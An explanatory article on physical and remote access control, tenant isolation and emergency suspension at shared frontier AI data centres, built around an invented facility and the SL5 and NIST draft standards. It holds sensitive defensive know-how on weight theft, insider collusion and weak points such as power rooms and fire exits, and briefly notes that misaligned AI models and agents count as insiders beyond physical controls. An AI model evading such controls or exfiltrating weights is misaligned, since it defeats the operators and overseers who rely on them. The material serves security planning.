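# Access control and emergency suspension at shared frontier AI data centres

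## What a shared AI data centre is and who holds rights in it

A shared AI data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers for training and running AI models. It is shared because two or more independent parties hold rights to own, operate, use or oversee it. Access control covers the rules and devices that determine who can enter the centre and who can use its computers remotely. Emergency suspension is the temporary withdrawal of access or computing capacity, immediately or at short notice, while the underlying agreement stays in force.

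Sharing has become common because frontier models, the most capable of their time, need more chips than most developers own. In November 2026, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, disclosed in a filing that it had commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. An earlier version of the filing showed that Anthropic owed roughly $250 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to figures in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). All three also develop AI models. A developer's most valuable property may therefore be on a rival's machines, in a building that few of the developer's staff have visited.

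### What a training cluster contains

A training cluster is a large number of accelerator chips wired together to work on one problem. Accelerators do the same simple arithmetic on very many numbers at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from all three companies, according to its announcement *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The chips also need ordinary processors, storage and high-speed networking. The rocket company SpaceX listed all of these, along with about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, when it described what it rents to Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

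The network matters more in training than in most other computing, because each chip works on its share of the data or the model and must exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. This cycle repeats for weeks, and one slow link delays every chip. Large training runs therefore work best on chips that sit close together, and a run that loses part of its cluster usually has to stop. Serving a finished model to customers, which engineers call inference, depends less on the network because it consists of many separate requests that can go to whichever machines are free. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives this difference as a likely reason why SpaceX leased out a cluster with several types of GPU, since the mixture suited training badly and Anthropic wanted the machines for inference.

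Storage holds the training data, the model itself and checkpoints, which are saved states of a training run that engineers can use to resume it.

The control plane is the software that starts, schedules, isolates and stops work on the cluster. An administrator with full rights over it can halt every job in the building from another country. Large tenants often add their own software layer on top. Anthropic's spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Such a layer lets a tenant choose what runs on the capacity it has, but the operator can still take that capacity away.

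A shared data centre also depends on power and cooling. Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre in Memphis that Anthropic rents, has more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts for each. Nearly all the electricity the machines draw turns into heat, so a cooling failure stops them almost as surely as a power cut. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), says in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that protection has to extend to substations, cable routes and every vendor with remote access.

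Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable thing in the building. Whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere without paying for the training. Developers mostly keep the sizes of their models secret, but as an illustration, a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second would move it in about 27 minutes. Copying the file also leaves the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice than the theft of chips, which would require lorries and leave empty racks. Checkpoints contain weights too, so a long training run can leave many files worth stealing.

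An operator who suspends access quickly can interrupt a theft or stop a model from running on the cluster, but no suspension or contract can disable a copy that has already left. Legal title does little to prevent copying either. According to the interpretation of SpaceX's prospectus in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, Anthropic still owns its models and data at the SpaceX sites. Ownership gives the company a claim in court against someone who copies them, but preventing the copying requires locks, encryption and guards.

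### Four forms of sharing

The simplest form of shared data centre is a lease between competitors. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all the capacity of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary makes the rival model Grok and had more chips than its users needed, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* explains. The arrangement is more complicated at Colossus II, a second site the companies share. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 there while it sold capacity to Anthropic, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). An owner that trains its own model beside a tenant's has to keep the two apart and choose between them when capacity runs short.

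Public research supercomputers are an older form of shared data centre. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, belongs to a joint body of the European Union and participating countries. The local research centre runs it, and scientists apply for time on it. So states can own a large machine together and admit outside users under set rules. But JUPITER has about 24,000 accelerators, roughly a ninth of the number at Colossus 1, and its main purpose is science, so it is weak evidence of how the same states would handle a frontier model with military uses.

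In a third form, the campus is in a foreign host state. The best-known case is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 owns and funds and where American firms are to operate the AI systems, according to Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*. The American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt campus in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Stargate UAE is only the first gigawatt, and the rest was still only planned in late October 2026, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). After Iranian strikes on data centres in the region, Emirati officials were also considering spreading the rest over several sites, according to unnamed sources quoted by Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).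 In mid-November an industry report still forecast that the first 200 megawatts would start before the end of the year, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, and by December no news outlet appears to have reported them running. A smaller project of this form has been further along for some time. In September 2024 the American government approved advanced chips for a facility in the UAE where Microsoft runs the cloud software inside G42's data centre.

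The multinational project is only a proposal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to bring frontier training runs together in facilities with extensive security controls. He says such institutions could take years or decades to build. No frontier training facility is known to operate under a treaty.

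### Roles, and the rights that go with them

The owner holds title to the building or the chips, which can have different owners. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself while partners supply the land and power and run the data centres. The operator runs the building and machines day to day, whether or not it owns them. Companies can divide this work, as G42 and Microsoft do. A tenant uses computing capacity in a facility it does not own.

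The host state is the state where the facility stands, and its police, courts and fire service have powers there that a private contract cannot remove. Another state may have licensed the export of the chips, on conditions that still bind the buyer after delivery. Finally, an inspector acting for a government, an international body or one of the parties checks whether the others are keeping to the rules.

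The rights to enter a shared data centre, to use its computers and to stop them are separate, and a party often has one without the others. A technician who services the cooling pumps may enter the hall every week without having an account on any machine. A tenant's researcher may use ten thousand chips without ever seeing one. The electricity company may have the right to cut the supply in an emergency, from a substation outside the fence, but no right to walk in or log in.

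Inspectors can work on site or remotely. Chavez expected American licences for chips in the UAE to include inspection rights, which would let an official look at the machines but not run anything on them. Belfield describes a remote method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges, in effect small puzzles, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

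One party can also hold several roles at once, which causes much of the distrust. Google is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Anthropic acknowledged in its stock-market filing that such overlaps can create incentives that do not fully match its own, as Observer reported. A cloud company has a legitimate reason to keep a switch that cuts off machines, because somebody must be able to isolate one that is broken or hijacked. But a tenant will reasonably want to know when a competitor may use that switch and who checks afterwards that the emergency was real.

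### An invented facility

A hypothetical shared data centre in country H contains 100,000 accelerator chips, about the number that Chavez gives for the first phase of Stargate UAE. Company O owns and operates the facility. Laboratory A rents 60,000 of the chips, and its competitor, laboratory B, rents the other 40,000. The chips came from state E under an export licence with conditions on who may use them and where they may be installed.

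The following is a rough outline of who may enter this facility, who may log in, and who may switch it off, assuming the parties have signed ordinary contracts and made no special rules for emergencies.

| Party | Enter | Log in | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company O | Yes, through its own staff and contractors | Yes, as administrator of the whole cluster | Everything, by software or at the power supply |
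| Laboratories A and B | Named staff, by arrangement with O | Each to its own chips | Each its own jobs |
| Country H | Officials acting under its law | No | By an order to O, or by cutting the power |
| State E | Only if the licence or an agreement with H allows inspections | No | By withdrawing permission, after which O must act |

The last column includes both rights and practical means, which different parties can hold. E may have every right to demand a stop, but the chips will keep running until someone in H shuts them down or cuts their power. O can stop everything, but doing so without good cause would breach its contracts with A and B. If E orders a stop and H forbids O to obey, O's engineers will have opposite instructions from two governments while controlling the only convenient way to stop the chips.

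Site access is permission for a person to enter the premises or a part of them. An engineer from A who comes to replace a failed storage drive has site access once O's guards are allowed to let her through the gate. A movement limit is a rule on where a person may go once inside, or where an object may be taken. The engineer may enter the hall with A's racks, but not B's hall. The failed drive may still hold a checkpoint of A's model, so O keeps it in the building until it is destroyed. Under the licence from E, the chips may not leave H.

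Remote access is permission to use or administer the machines over a network, without entering the data centre. A's researchers use the machines remotely when they start a training job from an office abroad. O's administrators have far more powerful access, since they can reassign chips or cut either laboratory off, and this makes their passwords more valuable to an intruder.

Suppose O notices that someone is using a password stolen from A to copy files, and blocks all of A's accounts. This is an emergency suspension. The lease stays in force, B carries on working, and A gets its access back once O and A have dealt with the intruder. Blocking the accounts may not stop a job that A started the day before, which O has to stop separately. An instruction to "suspend A" therefore needs to specify whether to stop the people, the jobs or both.

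Termination is the permanent end of the agreement or right of use. A removes its weights and data, O erases what remains, and O may rent the 60,000 chips to someone else. The longer a suspension lasts, the more it resembles termination for A, because a laboratory that has no chips for six months may fall far behind B while it is still formally a tenant, and may still be paying. According to Observer, roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's real contractual obligations are non-cancellable or fall due whether or not the company uses the capacity, though whether payment continues when the supplier suspends service depends on each contract's wording.

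## Entering the building and moving inside it

The operator of a data centre divides the site into nested zones, and permission to enter one does not include permission to enter the next. Each zone has its own entry rule, log, and list of people who need an escort. The central rule, from the American research organisation RAND's checklist *Baseline Security Controls*, is that only authorised personnel may enter areas with sensitive data. Deciding who is authorised is hard when the people with the keys work for one company and the most valuable files belong to another.

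Company O, which runs the invented facility for laboratories A and B, might divide it like this.

| Zone | Who may enter | What O logs | Who needs an escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds inside the fence | Staff, expected visitors, deliveries | Name, vehicle, time | Visitors, from the gate onwards |
| Offices and loading area | Badge holders and their guests | Every badge at every door, every crate and its seal | Guests and drivers |
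| Rooms for power and cooling | Technicians for that equipment | Badge, work order, time | Outside contractors |
| Data hall | People on a list that O and the tenant have agreed | Every person and object, in and out | Anyone without the highest vetting |
| Single rack | People whom a work order names | Which door opened, when, and the number of the new seal | Everyone works in company |

The *Physical and Environmental Protection Standard* from Zayo, an American network company, has separate sections on fencing, loading areas, visitors, keys, access audits, and police and court officers who come to the site. Built In's *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* recommends locks, tamper-evident seals and access logs for individual racks. It also warns that operators often overlook the rooms with power and cooling equipment. Someone in those rooms can stop the cluster, even though no weights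 are stored there.

The logs are most useful together. If the hall door records a badge that the gate never recorded, a reader has failed or somebody has lent a badge, and O should find out which. O writes the logs, but A and B have more to lose, so each laboratory needs a lease that lets it see the entries for its own racks.

The industry's own guidance is still general. *Securing Data Centers* (2025), published by the Security Industry Association, an American trade body, observed that power and cooling dominate discussion of data centres. In July 2026 the association published principles for physical security, which it intends as a foundation for more detailed advice later (Security Industry Association, 2026).

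### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes much further into the inner zones. It is a draft, version 0.1, that no laboratory has to follow, dated March 2026 and posted in a public research archive in May. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose participants include AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft thanks security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but notes that this does not mean they endorse all of it.

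The name Security Level 5 (SL5) comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo, who co-wrote the report, explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the report defined several security levels for AI systems, with SL5 the highest. The levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs to criminal groups to the routine operations of capable states. At SL5, a system could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

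Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. Their main intended user is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more for its own research than for sale to customers. They want to protect the weights, the research methods, and the data that go into and come out of a model. They also treat a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, though version 0.1 has no measures specific to that danger.

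The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as building thick walls and redesigning chips, because these cannot be done at short notice. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029.

The physical rules centre on Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is an area where staff may process or store protected information, and any computer with a network path to that information has to be inside one. Computers in a Black Zone have no network path to protected information. Both zones can be in the same building, so an office for cooling engineers can be a Black Zone a few metres from the racks.

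The rules for building a Red Zone come from ICD 705, a 2010 directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence for rooms where officials handle especially sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they cannot open. Pipes, ducts and cables may pass through the shell but must not leave gaps. Shielding stops the equipment's radio signals from escaping, and power conditioning hides changes in electricity use, since both can reveal what a computer is doing. These precautions are usually called TEMPEST. All equipment connects by cable, and wireless devices are not allowed inside.

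Every entrance and exit has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors to detect a second person slipping through. Sensors also cover the inside of the zone. Responders must arrive within five minutes of an alarm where protected material is kept in the open, and within 15 where it is in approved locked containers. A hall of running machines presumably falls under the five-minute rule, so guards would have to be on the site or very near it. Guards may need help against a state, but no American federal agency is responsible for leading a national response when someone targets data centres, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

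The personnel rules set five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one used for US government security clearances. At the top two levels, the organisation also interviews each person and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From SenL-3 upwards, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-5, some restrictions continue after they leave.

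Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the organisation logs everything they do. The two-person rule also applies to commands, so two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve any operation on the weights.

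Machines with direct access to the weights sit in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network that must be in a single building and has a physical cap on how fast data can leave it. The draft sets no figure for the cap, but at one megabit per second a two-terabyte model would take about six months to copy out. Larger transfers, such as a checkpoint that a laboratory wants at its second site, must therefore be carried out of the hall on encrypted drives. This makes checks at the doors more important, because a guard will see legitimate drives leaving and possibly stolen ones too. Every authorised transfer therefore needs a document that the guard can check against the drive.

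Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough against such attackers without government records, a classified contract or new law. They also question how much assurance a company provides by certifying its own site. Their draft lets the chief security officer or a site manager approve a Red Zone, whereas ICD 705 gives that job to government officials. They have not decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also make it difficult to monitor staff closely.

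The SL5 draft has two further gaps that matter for a shared building. It is written for a single organisation that employs the staff, owns the secrets and approves the rooms. If O's security officer certifies a hall that protects A's weights, A depends on the judgement of a supplier that may also be a competitor. Version 0.1 also has no controls for maintenance or storage media, so a manager cannot use it to find out whether a broken drive may leave the Red Zone. Adopters still have NIST's SP 800-53, the American catalogue of controls that the draft supplements, and a fuller version of the draft is to build on a stricter defence baseline.

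### NIST's draft and the standards already in use

NIST, the American standards institute, has begun its own work on AI data centres. It announced a two-day workshop for July 2026 on architecture and emerging standards, with access control among the topics. A few days after the workshop, it published a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

The draft divides a data centre into four zones, which are functions of the computer system rather than physical areas. The Computing Zone trains and runs models, and the Data Storage Zone holds the data. Users and administrators connect through the Access Zone, and the Management Zone holds the software that configures and monitors the rest.

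In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson recommend continuous checks on every user, device and program, extensive logs, and human approval before critical actions such as putting a model into production. They also recommend confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data centre's operator. They leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling equipment and the vetting of staff to a separate NIST project. The draft therefore covers almost nothing about who may enter the building, but it does describe the distrust that makes entry a problem, which it calls a three-way trust dilemma. Tenants want their data private, model owners want their weights safe, and operators want protection from harmful programs that tenants may run.

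Comments closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST appears not to have published a revision since. In late August, its page for the draft listed only the July version. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that American agencies have required contractors to follow earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53. Government contracts may therefore require data centres to follow the final version.

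Operators who cannot wait for new standards have to use general ones. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, compared several of the most common, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a training cluster. It found that none was designed for one, though many of their controls still apply. The standards do not single out weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets, and they give checkpoints in particular too little protection. Outside classified settings, they rarely recommend enough protection against signals that leak from equipment.

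Because checkpoints are omitted, O's inventory may list a failed drive only as "storage, faulty", which gives the technician no reason to treat it differently from a broken fan. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from a strict version of SP 800-53 and adding rules for AI equipment, as Thiergart and colleagues did for the SL5 draft. However, the Foundation studied only data centres with one owner and one tenant. Shared data centres have the same gaps and also need a way to decide whose rule applies when two tenants want different ones.

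### Replacing a failed chip

Neither the SL5 draft nor NIST's draft describes a repair in a shared hall. The example below applies their rules where they exist and otherwise assumes choices that O, A and B would have to make in their contracts.

Most racks in the invented facility are in separate halls for A and B. One hall holds racks from both, with a wire partition between the rows, and O runs it as a Red Zone. When a chip fails in A's row, A's engineers move the work to a spare machine and tell O that it may switch off the faulty server. O's duty manager issues a work order that names the rack, the part, the technician and the hour. A has to approve the order because its weights may be on the server. B receives notice but has no veto, since a competitor could use one to hold up A's repairs indefinitely.

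The replacement comes from O's store, where staff have already matched its serial number to the delivery papers. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-ray or electrical tests. They also want the buyer to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the security functions work. After these checks, O seals the part and records the seal's number.

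The technician works for O and has a mid-level clearance, say SenL-3. A guard checks her face and badge against the work order. She leaves her phone and her own tools in a locker and uses O's tools and diagnostic computer, which never leave the hall, so the guards don't have to search a laptop for copied files after every repair. She goes through the mantrap alone, and the log records the time and the sealed part she is carrying.

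Inside, two people with SenL-5 clearance stay with her. The SL5 draft does not settle which company they should come from. If both work for O, A has to trust O completely, while if both work for A, another company's staff are directing work on O's machines. It seems better for each company to provide one person and for either of them to have the right to stop the job. O and A would then have to recognise each other's vetting, which may take longer to negotiate than the rest of the arrangement.

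B mainly needs to know that nobody touched its racks. The racks stay locked, and B can compare the seals and door logs with its own records afterwards, or pay for an observer to attend. Security cameras may not be available. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit cameras in Red Zones in a rule about conferencing equipment, and it is unclear whether the rule covers fixed security cameras. If it does, the escorts have to do all the monitoring.

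The technician opens A's rack, takes out the server and replaces the chip. The escorts write down both serial numbers and fit a new seal to the rack. Before the new chip receives any of A's data, it must pass attestation, a check that confirms its identity with a cryptographic key from the factory and confirms that it is running approved firmware (the permanent software inside the hardware). A can verify the result itself, without relying on O.

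The manufacturer may want the broken chip back to honour the warranty, but under state E's export licence it may not leave country H, and A wants nothing to leave that might hold its data. An accelerator's working memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, but other components on the board may keep theirs. The contract should rank these interests in advance. Failed drives already stay in the building until O destroys them. A sensible default for chips is to return them to the manufacturer only if A agrees and E permits it. O may have to buy a warranty that does not require failed parts to be returned.

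Until then somebody has to look after the part. The *Traditional Security Checklist* (STIG Viewer, 2026), an American defence checklist for areas with equipment on the classified SIPRNet network, requires equipment and removable media to be under the direct control and observation of an authorised person, under guard, or in an approved locked container. The escorts therefore put the chip, and any drive from the same server, into a locked container inside the hall. Later one person from O and one from A watch the destruction and sign a record with the serial numbers. E should get a copy for the chips, because without a record it cannot tell whether a missing chip was destroyed or smuggled out.

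The technician leaves through the mantrap. The work order is the only thing she takes out that she did not bring in. O sends A the log entries and confirms to B that B's racks stayed shut.

### Whether strict zoning protects the weights

The argument for these controls has four premises. The first is that readable copies of the weights exist only inside the inner zone. The second is that every person and object leaving the zone passes a door where a guard can refuse passage. The third is that nobody is alone inside and the people who watch are trustworthy. The fourth is that the network offers no easier way out, which depends on how well software keeps tenants and outsiders apart. If all four hold, stealing a copy requires at least two vetted people to conspire and then get it past the guards.

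The limits of current chips give some support to the argument for escorts. Confidential computing hides data from whoever runs the machine, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. The hardware is therefore not designed to protect against a person with access to the open server. Better chips are years away, but operators can already lock the hall.

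There is little direct evidence. Version 0.1 is a specification, and Thiergart and colleagues report no trial of it in a working data centre. Governments have long used secure rooms where analysts read documents, but those rooms do not contain tens of thousands of machines that break down and need outsiders to repair them.

The premise about trustworthy people looks the weakest. Suppose 100 people at the facility have the highest clearance, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one is willing is 39 percent, but the chance that at least two are is only 9 percent, and those two would still have to be on duty together. The two-person rule therefore removes much of the danger if dishonest employees turn up by chance. But a state with a billion dollars will recruit the second person deliberately, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that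 private vetting would catch such recruits.

SP 800-53 suggests rotating the people who share such duties to make collusion harder, but rotation can also bring together two people who are already colluding. If two of the 100 are working together and everyone has a fixed partner chosen by lot, the chance that the two are partners is about one percent. If O instead draws a new pair for each of three shifts a day, they have about a 20 percent chance of sharing at least one shift within a year. Rotation still seems worthwhile, because a fixed partner gives a thief years to win over one colleague, but nobody should know the assignments long in advance.

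Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because they act on their own inside the system. No door affects them.

Contractors in unfinished halls are harder to fit into the scheme. Large campuses open in stages, so O may be running A's models in the first hall while several hundred builders work on the next. O cannot vet them all as custodians of weights or escort each one. The practical answer is for O to treat the new hall as outside the Red Zone, with its own gate and no network link to the finished one, and to inspect it thoroughly before any weights arrive. Security then depends heavily on the inspectors, who may have only days to find something that builders had months to hide in the walls. O can reduce this risk by keeping its own people on the building site from the start, or at least when workers close up walls and lay cables. Power and cooling lines that serve both halls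 remain a weak point, and the SL5 draft does not yet specify how to separate them.

The most frequent drawback is delayed repairs. Hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If one in 20 of A's 60,000 chips fails each year, O has about eight to replace every day. Providing two escorts for 90 minutes each time takes 24 hours of work a day, or full shifts for three people, which a company of O's size can afford. A stalled training run is more expensive, because one hour's wait for all 60,000 chips wastes as much computing as a single chip can do in nearly seven years.

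A can avoid most of that loss with spare machines and with software that lets the remaining machines redo only the lost part of a step, as Guo and Tomlinson recommend. The technician can then replace several chips in one daily visit. Without such preparation, a manager whose run stalls at three in the morning, with no escort on site, will be tempted to break the escort rule and let the technician in alone.

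The strictest access controls may suit only some facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 buildings that run finished models, which RAND thinks operators could build now with proven technology. However, it lists restricted physical access, along with limited connectivity and fixed software, among the reasons the design does not suit general use. It recommends these buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training usually requires more frequent software and hardware changes than running a finished model, so the same restrictions would probably hinder work at a training site more.

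The second premise does not hold for fire exits. People must be able to leave a burning hall at once, without a badge or a partner, and a mantrap that releases one person at a time would delay them. The SL5 draft requires mantraps at exits as well as entrances and contains no evacuation procedure, although SP 800-53 tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two-person approval when safety needs an immediate response. O therefore needs separate, alarmed exits that anyone can open from inside, preferably leading into a fenced yard where guards can count people and keep them together until the danger is over.

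Firefighters will enter the hall without clearance and with no time to wait for an escort. A and B should accept this in the lease. Before the hall reopens, O checks the seals on every rack and counts the drives with someone from each laboratory. If one of A's drives is missing, A should assume somebody has it and replace any keys that were on it.

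## Using the machines without entering

A locked hall keeps strangers away from the racks, but most people who use a data centre never go there. In the invented facility, laboratory A's researchers and many of company O's administrators log in remotely, so O also needs rules for identifying each user and limiting what that person may do and for how long.

Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer for AI research, is a useful example because the University of Bristol, which runs it, has published much about how its logins work. It is not a frontier training site, and most of its users have less to keep secret than A or its competitor B, because the university's *Access Terms* forbid commercial use and require users to share useful results with the public.

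### One login, step by step

The design combines federated identity with zero trust. Federated identity means that a user's home institution, usually her university, checks who she is and vouches for her to the data centre, which never holds her password. Zero trust means that the data centre treats all connections the same wherever they come from, and checks every request to confirm who is making it and that this person has permission. An intruder who gets past the guards and plugs in a laptop should therefore face the same checks as one on another continent.

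Suppose a chemist at another British university wants to train a model on Isambard-AI. She first needs a place on a project, normally one with a grant from UKRI, the national research funder. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Project Policies* makes each project's principal investigator responsible for who can use its computing time.

Once the investigator has added her, the chemist runs a small program called Clifton on her laptop. It opens a web page where she signs in with her university account, and the centre may also ask for a one-time code from her phone. An identity service called MyAccessID passes the university's confirmation of her identity to Bristol, which checks its own list of projects to decide what she may use. If she leaves her job and the university closes her account, she can no longer sign in, even if nobody tells Bristol.

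Clifton then downloads a certificate, a signed file that the cluster accepts in place of a password. In an example from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, the certificate names the user's projects and is valid for 11 hours and 59 minutes. Anyone who steals it along with the chemist's private key has at most half a day to log in. The chemist also has a separate user ID for each project, and the Centre's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids anyone else from using it. This is a form of role-based access, in which a person has permissions only while holding the role they belong to, such as project member or administrator.

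A user logs in and submits her job to Slurm, the scheduler, which starts it when enough machines are free. The job carries on even if her certificate expires while it waits or runs, because the certificate only controls whether she can open a connection. For the same reason, refusing her a new certificate would not close a session she had left open.

The university also records how people use the machine. Each ID belongs to one person on one project, so staff investigating a suspicious job can find out who started it and for which project. If someone used a stolen login, however, the job appears to come from the account's owner. Bristol's terms make users responsible for everything done under their accounts, authorised or not, but this does not prevent someone from using a stolen login.

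Administrators and project managers need tighter rules because they can grant access to others. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a design for another shared research platform, would prevent anyone from both requesting and approving a new tenant, a dataset or a larger quota. Time-limited access would expire automatically, and the operator would review permissions every quarter.

### Keeping tenants apart

Two tenants with valid logins may run jobs side by side on the same network. Tenant isolation means the measures that stop one of them from reading or disturbing the other's work. It is hardest to achieve on the fast network between the chips. To save time, machines in a large cluster write directly into one another's memory over this network, and these writes bypass the operating system, which can filter ordinary traffic.

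Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, tested a solution on a group of Isambard-AI machines. Each job gets a network number, and the switches deliver its traffic only to machines with the same number. The network card also checks the identity of the container, or separate software environment, that is asking to connect. Software inside a container cannot change that identity.

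In tests, two containers with the same number could communicate, but changing one of the numbers made the connection fail. A third container, given a victim's number and service ID as if it had stolen them, still could not connect because it was the wrong container.

The isolation had almost no effect on speed. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds under Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, compared with 2.22 without it, but turning on the isolation added no meaningful delay. Large messages reached the network's full speed either way. These measurements were between pairs of machines, so they don't show how a training run on thousands would behave.

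The evidence for security is more limited. Watson and colleagues describe their attack on a system they had set up themselves as a preliminary test. Jobs that used the fast network also had to run with unusually broad privileges, which the researchers admit undermines the isolation. Each network card supported only three isolated containers at a time.

They also found that a finished job kept its network number until somebody deleted the job's entry, so the system would gradually run out of numbers. They set the system to delete entries after a fixed time and plan to look into an archive that would preserve the history. O should have such an archive before it copies the design, or it will erase evidence that an investigator may need.

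CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, puts a separate processor in each server to enforce isolation. This should help when a tenant, or someone who has broken into the tenant's account, takes full control of the server's main processor. CoreWeave also says that it can revoke access immediately, but the post making this claim is undated and gives no test results.

### What a tenant can check for itself

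These measures protect A from B but do little to protect it from O. On Isambard-AI, the operator installs the modified drivers that enforce the isolation, so a dishonest administrator could in principle install weaker ones. The trial also included a sealed area for medical data, which its designers intend to prevent the host from seeing into. According to the Alan Turing Institute, which helped to design the area, the organisation that brings the data, rather than Bristol, is responsible for user identities and for encryption on its own side. Stored data is also encrypted, but chips have to work on decrypted data, and a person with full control of an ordinary server can read its memory.

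Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by encrypting a job's memory or blocking access to it. Remote attestation lets A check over the network that this protection is on before sending anything valuable.

A starts by sending the machine a random number, so that the chip cannot replay an old answer. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a key installed at the factory. A checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it trusts. A waits until both checks pass before sending the key that unlocks its weights.

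A correct answer shows that a genuine chip started up with the expected software. The software may still have flaws, and the chip may be in a different building from the one in the contract. A also cannot tell whether someone has opened the server and attached a probe. According to the SL5 draft, makers of commercial accelerators still did not design against this attack in March 2026. A therefore still needs the seals and escorts.

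Attestation also has to cover every component that handles unencrypted data. A training job spreads its data over thousands of accelerators, ordinary processors and network cards. CoreWeave says it is still developing a system to verify all three together, from start-up until the job ends. Without such a system, every accelerator could pass A's check while unencrypted data went through a network card that nobody had checked.

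### An administrator who can stop a job but not read it

A may still want O to be able to stop its jobs in an emergency. With confidential computing, O's duty administrator can do this without being able to read the jobs, because stopping a job requires access only to the control plane or the power supply, not to A's encryption keys.

The University of Bristol similarly reserves the power to halt any program when this is necessary to protect the system, other users' work or the university's legitimate interests. It may also halt or slow a data transfer. Slowing a transfer is useful as a less drastic step than halting it. If O suspects that someone is copying two terabytes of weights, it can cut A's outgoing connection from ten gigabits per second to ten megabits. The copy would then take more than 18 days instead of 27 minutes, and training could continue in the meantime.

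The administrator would have little evidence to go on. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that supply computing capacity can probably tell a large training job from inference by using billing records and basic hardware data. They can also estimate how much computing the job has used. But without access to the tenant's code and data, they cannot tell what data a model is training on or whether the tenant has run a particular safety test. So O could see that A's job was disrupting the network or had passed an agreed limit on computing. If somebody warned that A's model was dangerous, O would need confirmation from someone with access to A's code and data.

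Restarting the job is riskier than stopping it. A dishonest administrator could stop the job, load altered software and start it again. If A's system then released its keys automatically, the administrator could read everything. A therefore has to repeat the attestation at every restart and withhold the keys if the fingerprint has changed. O should also give the power to stop jobs and the power to install software to different people.

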